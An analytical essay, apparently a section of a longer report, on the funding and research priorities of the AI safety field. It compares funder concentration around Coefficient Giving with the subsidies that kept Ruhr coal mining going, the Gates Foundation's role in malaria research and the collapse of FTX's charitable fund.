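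Slow projects are more likely to become irrelevant before they finish. If each year there is a 40% chance that a change in AI makes a topic irrelevant, a three-month project has an 88% chance of finishing while its topic still matters, and a three-year project has a 22% chance. The three-year project would have to be about four times as valuable per month of work to be the better choice. If the yearly chance were 10%, it would need to be only about a third more valuable per month.

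MIRI and Google DeepMind both moved away from slow technical research, as did METR, which began in a theory group. These are only a few cases, and a researcher who turned to long-term theory would probably not announce it. MIRI and DeepMind also had good reasons to move, since both had tried slow research and been disappointed. Still, if the field were only correcting its mistakes, one might expect some prominent moves toward slow research too.

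Some people in the field worry that basic questions will get less attention just as AI becomes most dangerous. AI companies recruit safety researchers to make their products safer, which is interesting and increasingly important work. That leaves fewer people to ask, for example, whether AI that accepts correction is the right goal. *Have we already lost?* suggests that Anthropic alone now employs most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, although this is an impression and not a count.

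AI agents could make the problem worse. If everyone uses the same few agents, projects that suit them will look easier and faster than others. Any bias in the agents towards certain methods would also reach the whole field at once. No data yet show that this is happening, but it is plausible because the automated researchers had a score to improve, which is the kind of task that agents should find easiest.

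Commenters on the DeepMind post argued about this. One objected that the most important scientific breakthroughs rarely come from people who can say in advance what their work will be useful for. He cited Newton and Darwin, and thought much of the field had stopped trying to solve the whole problem. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements, which can greatly reduce the danger even if nobody ever finds a complete solution. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects that if researchers judge interpretability only by whether it beats simpler methods, the work that survives will be whatever passes that test, whether or not it helps anyone understand a model.

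Members of the DeepMind team disagree about how much open-ended research the field needs, but they agree that some people should do it. They think there is already too much, because researchers enjoy it. That may be true of interpretability, where hundreds of people recently worked towards an ambitious goal. The claim is less convincing for smaller theoretical agendas, some of which only a few people work on.

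The team is also betting that the first truly dangerous systems will look roughly like today's language models. It suggests that anyone who doubts this work on topics that have stayed relevant for years across different designs, such as how neural networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Such work can take three years without becoming obsolete, which is probably not true of a study of how one company's models write out their reasoning.

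## Funders and established organizations

Companies, unions and politicians in the Ruhr got the rest of Germany to pay for decades of unprofitable mining. Nobody in AI safety has that kind of political power, but most of the field's outside money comes from one funder, and that concentration could also keep old work going.

### How the Ruhr got its subsidies

The alliance started inside the companies. A 1951 law put worker representatives on the supervisory boards of large coal and steel companies, and a board could not appoint or dismiss the director in charge of staff if most of those representatives objected. So when coal sales fell in the late 1950s, managers and union officials were already used to settling things together. Both wanted to keep the mines open, the managers to protect their investments and the union to protect jobs that paid better than most in the region.

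The jobs then brought political support. Half a million miners, with their families and the shopkeepers who served them, were too many voters for any party to ignore. The Social Democrats became the miners' party early on, but the coal group in the state parliament had members from every party. A report from the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation, which has ties to the left-wing party Die Linke, centres its account on a "triangle" of unions, Social Democrats and mining companies. The coalition also argued, with some reason, that a country with its own coal depended less on foreign oil, and the 1973 oil crisis made this more persuasive.

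The money came from people outside the region. Dahlbeck and colleagues describe a 1965 law that gave power stations tax breaks for burning German coal instead of oil. In 1974 another law set how much coal electricity companies had to buy, and a surcharge on electricity bills, the "coal pfennig", covered the extra cost. Germany's constitutional court struck the surcharge down in 1994, and from 1996 the money came out of public budgets.

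Subsidies peaked that year at about €6.7 billion, according to *Steinkohlebergbau*, a German economic study. That was about €80 for each person in Germany. German hard coal mines employed 130,300 people in 1990 and 58,100 in 2000, so the subsidy came to between €51,000 and €115,000 per job. Few people change their vote over €80 a year, but a miner whose job depends on the subsidy very likely will. *Hard Coal Subsidies* adds that the payments kept rising until the mid-1990s even though the industry mattered less and less to the labour market. By then the coalition must have relied more on its habits and institutions than on its votes.

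The federal government did sometimes use its funding to apply pressure. In the late 1960s it threatened to withdraw all support unless the mine owners merged their mines, and in 1969 a single new company, Ruhrkohle AG, took over 52 of them. The owners kept their land, their housing and the profitable parts of their businesses, and the union won a guarantee that every closure would come with a plan for the workers. The subsidies also continued.

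In 2007 Germany passed a law to end hard coal subsidies by 2018. German hard coal cost about €250 a tonne to produce, while the market price was €80, according to Enerdata's *Germany closed its last black coal mine*. Dahlbeck and her co-authors call the cost of the slow exit enormous, but they credit the exit with sparing the Ruhr the social upheaval that British mining regions went through. People elsewhere in Germany paid much of the cost, and the miners and their towns got most of the benefit.

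### A payer inside the coalition

AI safety has almost none of this political machinery. Its 1,100 or so people are too few to matter much as a voting bloc, and no minister has to explain to voters why a grant to an interpretability team has ended. AI companies can use money and jobs to influence politicians, but they do so mainly to defend the AI industry, not any particular safety agenda.

Most German electricity customers had nothing to gain from the mines and probably didn't know what they were paying for them. The AI safety field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, by contrast, knows what it pays, employs specialists who share many of its grantees' worries, and wants the work to succeed. Established organizations don't need to lobby it as the mining companies lobbied the government. This avoids a lot of waste, but it also removes a source of resistance. German taxpayers had a simple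 reason to object to expensive coal, while a donor who shares its grantees' view of the problem has no such reason to object when a research agenda stops being useful.

A donor can also withdraw funding much faster than a government. The miners had eleven years' notice that their subsidies would end, while a foundation can stop renewing grants next year, and its grantees can't vote it out. Established AI safety organizations are therefore less secure than the Ruhr's companies were. This makes it harder for them to defend an outdated agenda, but it also gives them more reason to please their funders.

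### How concentrated the money is

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, has the most complete figures, although many are best guesses from public information. The bulletin includes Manifund's own small funding platform.

| Funder | Background | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna | 409 | 1,000 |
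| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Advises wealthy donors | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit that also invests in companies | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | not listed | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | 35 | 64 |
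| Lightcone Commons | Several donors, including Tallinn and Moskovitz | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and his wife Wendy | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organization that now makes grants | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Jan Beckers, a German investor | not listed | 10 |
| Manifund | Many individual donors | 6 | 8 |
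| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 4 |
| Total | | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient gave $409 million of the $566 million listed for 2025, or 72%. The Herfindahl index, which is the sum of each funder's squared share, was about 0.54, and Coefficient accounted for about 0.52 of that. This makes the field more concentrated than one with two equal funders. In 2026 Coefficient's share should fall to 54% and the index to about 0.33, roughly what three equal funders would produce. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 0.18, although they designed that threshold for companies selling to customers.

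These numbers are imprecise. The $1 billion for 2026 covers all the catastrophic risks that Coefficient works on, including pandemics. If $700 million of it goes to AI, Coefficient's share would be 45% and the index about 0.26. The 2025 figure also includes $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general, without which Coefficient's share would be 67%. But Coefficient's public database leaves out some AI grants, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

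The list also has gaps and some double counting. Astralis gave more than $30 million in its first 18 months, none of which appears under 2025. Even if all of it belonged there, Coefficient's share would still be 69%. Money can also appear twice, for example when Coefficient supports BlueDot and BlueDot makes grants of its own. Manifund thinks this doesn't change the overall picture much.

A larger omission is what the AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Glass.ai counted 373 safety staff at four companies. If each costs $1 million in pay and computing, which is only a guess, adding that $373 million would cut Coefficient's share for 2025 to 44%. The field as a whole depends less on Coefficient than the table suggests, but non-profits can't apply for money spent on in-house teams, so the table is the better guide for an organization that wants to stay independent of the AI companies.

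Some of the other funders on the list also depend on Moskovitz. He supplied $29 million (46%) of the $63 million in SFF's main 2026 round, and Lightcone's organizers expected about $5 million from him for its first round. Adding both to Coefficient's total raises its share only from 54% to 56%. This shared dependence matters more to a group that Coefficient has turned down, because SFF is one of the obvious places to try next. SFF has its own evaluators, though, so Coefficient's judgement doesn't determine who gets his money there.

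### Which projects get chosen

Funders influence the field most directly by deciding which projects to support. Coefficient, Longview and Macroscopic mostly find grants through their own research, and Astralis takes no unsolicited requests. According to Manifund, only six of the thirteen funders accept general applications. Those six expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the total. Applicants have somewhat more openings than this figure suggests, because Coefficient also runs calls for training programmes and events, takes some general applications for work that builds up the field, and in September invited founders to propose new organizations. However, it published a list of the initiatives it wants, so proposals that match the list have the best chance.

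People without a track record now have a different place to apply for funding. The Long-Term Future Fund, once a natural first stop for individuals, made between 100 and 200 grants a year until 2024. It made 20 in 2025 and closed in August 2026. BlueDot has since made far more grants, 1,276 by November, but they average only about $7,200, enough for a small project or a few weeks of someone's time. Coefficient has also moved its grants for people changing careers to BlueDot and is paying BlueDot to run them, so some of the money for newcomers still comes from Coefficient.

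Established organizations sometimes help judge newcomers. In 2026 SFF created a panel of nine outside organizations to comment on 30 to 35 disputed grants. The four it has named include the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. People who know a subject usually work in it, and SFF's managers say the panel can't approve or veto anything. But these organizations may hire from the same small pool as the applicants and compete with them for money. Mining companies in the Ruhr had a similar motive for keeping other employers off their land.

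Funders don't always get what they planned, which counts against the idea that a few insiders decide everything. SFF divided its 2026 round into three tracks and expected to spend $2–4 million on one called Freedom. After the evaluators made their choices, that track received $31.2 million, more than either of the others. Twelve evaluators working separately can apparently produce a result their organizer didn't expect, which is harder when a single team both plans the round and chooses the grants.

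### What grantees don't propose

Ideas that people drop because they expect a funder to dislike them are much harder to track than rejected applications.

Suppose an organization gets 70% of its income from one donor and has savings equal to a year's spending. If the donor leaves, its other income covers 30% of its costs, so the savings last about 17 months. If two donors each provided 35% instead, the savings would last about 34 months after one left. An organization with one main donor therefore has much more reason to ask what that donor will think before it changes direction.

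There is some evidence that grantees consider how funders will react to their plans. An adviser to wealthy donors wrote in July 2026 that he had sat in strategy meetings where people wondered how Coefficient would react to a plan. This is one person's recollection, and he works mainly in global health and other causes. Considering a funder's reaction is sensible when the funder knows the subject well. It becomes a problem when an organization gives up on a good idea without finding out what the funder thinks of it.

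Funders can discourage people without meaning to. In October 2026, SFF withdrew a grant it had recommended to a researcher because it found the researcher's public statements contrary to its values. The withdrawal may well have been justified, and nothing suggests the dispute was about a research agenda, but some applicants will probably be more careful about what they post, including on other subjects.

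Other evidence suggests that grantees can criticize Coefficient's circle safely. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, published a long article on the field's insularity that described the funder's personal ties to the people it supports. Coefficient had also paid prizes for essays that challenged its own views on AI. Neither example is conclusive, since general complaints about groupthink are common in the field and carry little risk. A proposal to shut down a funder's favourite agenda would be a harder test.

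The terms of a grant probably matter as much as who gives it. In 2025 Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years for general support, which BlueDot can spend on whatever it thinks best. A grant for one named project is more like Germany's 1974 coal law, which paid only if people kept burning coal. But an organization with three years of secure general support can also continue work it ought to drop.

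### Shared staff and personal ties

Having several funders adds little variety if the same people advise them all. Transformer reports that METR has hired people from Coefficient and Longview. METR began at the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organization that became Coefficient, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

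The smaller funders also have people in common. JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and sits on an advisory board at Schmidt Sciences. Michael Belinsky led AI safety grants at Schmidt Sciences until July 2026, when he moved to the OpenAI Foundation. Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund and evaluates applications for Lightcone Commons, where several former managers of the Long-Term Future Fund also plan to continue their work.

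Conflicts of interest are mostly what one would expect in a field with so few grantmakers. Manifund estimates that thirteen funders have the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff working on AI safety, 75 of them at Coefficient. The Tactical Opportunities Fund expects to distribute $40 million this year with about one person. Grantmakers who know each other can warn colleagues about a dishonest applicant and avoid funding the same work twice. Transformer's sources say people generally handle the conflicts in good faith.

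The drawback is that a second funder's opinion may not be independent of the first's. If an unusual but good project has a 30% chance with each of two funders, and they judge it independently, it has a 51% chance of convincing at least one. If the second funder follows the first's advice, the chance stays at 30%. An applicant rejected by both may reasonably conclude that the idea is bad.

Coefficient has tried to address financial conflicts of interest. In October 2026 it said that when it invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, it and Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that their support for AI policy stays free of any financial interest in companies the policy would affect. No similar arrangement exists for conflicts that come from friendship or shared beliefs.

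### One large funder or two

The same adviser would rather have two Coefficients of the present size than one twice as big. He runs an advisory firm and a small global health fund, as he acknowledges, so he has something to gain if donors look beyond the largest organizations.

He argues that when one funder dominates, a single programme officer's mistake can close an organization, and a scandal at the funder would hurt everyone it funds. He also thinks one organization can't be good at every kind of grant, because a $100 million proposal takes months to check, while someone starting a project needs $100,000 before their savings run out. Finally, he argues that a dominant funder shapes what other people consider worth evaluating, which is similar to the worry about shared framings.

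Splitting Coefficient's $1 billion between two equal funders would lower the 2026 index from 0.33 to about 0.18. Whether the two would make different decisions depends on who works at the second one. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so a new foundation would probably hire some from Coefficient, who would bring their judgements with them. The adviser replies that there are plenty of capable people outside this circle, including many of the roughly 260,000 aid workers who recently lost their jobs. Those aid workers would suit global health better than AI safety, where a grantmaker has to judge technical proposals.

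Two large funders would also need to coordinate, or they might both pay for one project and neglect another. They would duplicate some staff too. These costs seem modest next to $1 billion a year.

A more serious objection to having several independent funders is that only one of them needs to be reckless or mistaken for a harmful project to get money. Suppose each funder has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous project, such as research that would mostly help someone build a weapon. The project then has a 5% chance of being funded if there is one funder, about 10% if there are two and 54% if there are fifteen. Having more funders also helps good unusual projects. If each of five funders had a 30% chance of approving such a project, it would have an 83% chance of being funded, compared with 23% for the dangerous one.

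Having a handful of large funders therefore looks better than having either one or fifty, provided that they share information about possible harms and decide everything else separately. The adviser agrees, and he expects there to be fewer than fifteen funders of comparable size. He also points out that a single funder can still make harmful grants, because it has no peer to talk it out of a bad idea.

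He cites Warren Buffett's gift to the Gates Foundation as a warning. In 2006 Buffett pledged most of his fortune to it instead of setting up his own foundation. Many people admired the decision because it avoided duplicating staff. But it also made a very large funder much larger, and less than two years later one of the foundation's partners complained.

### Malaria research and the Gates Foundation

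In February 2008 the *New York Times* reported on a memo by Arata Kochi, the head of the World Health Organization's malaria programme. Kochi wrote that the Gates Foundation's growing dominance risked stifling the variety of views among malaria scientists. He said that many leading malaria scientists belonged to a "cartel" with linked funding, and that independent reviewers were getting harder to find because each member had an interest in protecting the others' work.

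Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health programme, disagreed. He said that the foundation did not hold scientists captive and encouraged outside review.

One of the disputes behind the memo was over whether the World Health Organization should recommend giving babies doses of a malaria drug at their vaccination visits, as foundation-backed researchers wanted. Kochi thought the evidence was weak and complained of aggressive pressure. Later in 2008, a foundation-funded expert panel of the US Institute of Medicine judged the treatment worth pursuing. The World Health Organization recommended it for some parts of Africa in 2010, after trials showed that it prevented nearly a third of malaria cases in a baby's first year.

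So the foundation seems to have been broadly right about the treatment. But Kochi's complaint about reviewers is equally serious whether or not the drug worked. His memo is weak evidence that diversity fell, because it is one official's account and he had his own institution's authority to defend.

His complaint about reviewers could apply to AI safety. Suppose a journal picks five reviewers at random from people who live on outside grants, and 72% of those people depend on Coefficient. Most of the panel would be free of Coefficient's money only about 14% of the time. Editors can improve those odds by asking academics with university salaries or staff at the AI companies, though company staff have their own interests. Malaria research also had a large public body whose officials could object on the record. The nearest equivalent in AI safety is probably the UK's AI Security Institute, which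 has its own budget from the government.

### Changing direction quickly

Concentrated funding has the advantage of speed. Coefficient could put $200 million, a fifth of its 2026 budget, into a neglected problem. That is as much as Longview, the third-largest funder on the list, expects to give in total. Ten smaller foundations would first have to agree that the problem mattered. In July 2026 Coefficient announced $160 million for a single organization, Resolution. If a new kind of model made half of today's tests useless, a funder of that size could pay for replacements within months.

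In the Ruhr, by contrast, changing course required agreement among companies, unions, a state parliament and a federal government. Safety researchers are also easier to redirect with money than most scientists are. If the field is stuck, its best hope is therefore probably a dominant donor who notices. But the same donor may be the reason it is stuck, and can also quickly send everyone in the wrong direction.

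Funding can also disappear quickly. In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, launched a charitable fund that planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps up to $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million, much of it to AI safety and related causes. In November the fund's whole staff resigned, and FTX went bankrupt the next day. People who had left jobs because they were promised a grant suddenly had no income.

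The lawyers handling FTX's bankruptcy could also try to recover grants that had already been paid, to repay its customers. The Alignment Research Center announced that it would return a $1.25 million grant. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) considered helping some of the affected groups. But technology shares had also fallen sharply that year, reducing the fortune that funded it, and it temporarily paused most new commitments in this area while it worked out how much it could afford.

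FTX's collapse is a reason to have several funders, since organizations that relied on FTX alone did worst. It also shows that two funders aren't fully independent if their wealth is in similar assets. Bankman-Fried's wealth was in cryptocurrency and Moskovitz's mostly in technology shares, and both fell in 2022.

### Money from AI companies and their staff

The next large donors are likely to be people who got rich from AI. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and many employees have promised shares. By one estimate, charities could receive more than $37 billion, twenty times the total that Manifund lists for 2026. Much of it would go to causes other than AI safety, and the shares could lose value before anyone sells them.

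This money would reduce the field's reliance on Moskovitz. It might do less to spread out decisions about what to fund, because newly rich people who still work long hours at an AI company will want advice. Longview's purpose is to give such advice, and Coefficient is expanding its own advisory service for large donors, for which it appointed a new head in October 2026. If most donors from Anthropic follow these two organizations' recommendations, a few people will still choose the field's projects, even though it will have hundreds of donors.

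New donors also bring a conflict of interest. Someone whose fortune consists of Anthropic shares may gladly fund better tests of AI models but hesitate to fund a campaign to halt their development. But Tallinn was an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic, and his priorities for SFF include speed limits on AI, veto committees and off-switches. Astralis avoids the problem by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees.

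Wealth held in AI shares should be greatest when AI is advancing fastest, which is when safety work is most urgent. But after a serious accident, governments might restrict the companies, and share prices could fall just as researchers needed money to find out what had gone wrong.

The OpenAI Foundation is the largest new funder on Manifund's list, and its figure in the table, an estimated $250 million, is the least certain. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which includes the safety of AI models, defences against biological and cyber attacks, and AI's effects on young people. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the programme. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of recipients, and it has no way for safety researchers to apply. Without the foundation, Coefficient's expected share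 for 2026 rises from 54% to 62% and the index from 0.33 to 0.42, so part of the apparent spread of funding depends on grants that outsiders can't yet check.

The foundation's independence from OpenAI will be hard to judge until the list appears. A grant to a group that has criticized OpenAI's models would be encouraging. Grants only for work on biological and cyber threats might be very useful, but they would not show whether the foundation would fund research that could delay an OpenAI product.

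Public funding could bring in a different kind of decision-maker. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project pools contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Schmidt Sciences, the Tactical Opportunities Fund and others. A company that contributes to a shared fund has less control over each grant than one that pays a researcher directly, at least if officials make the choices. But the backers haven't published how much each gave, so outsiders can't tell how much the fund would lose if one company left. The fund holds a little over £27 million, about what Coefficient expects to give away in two weeks.
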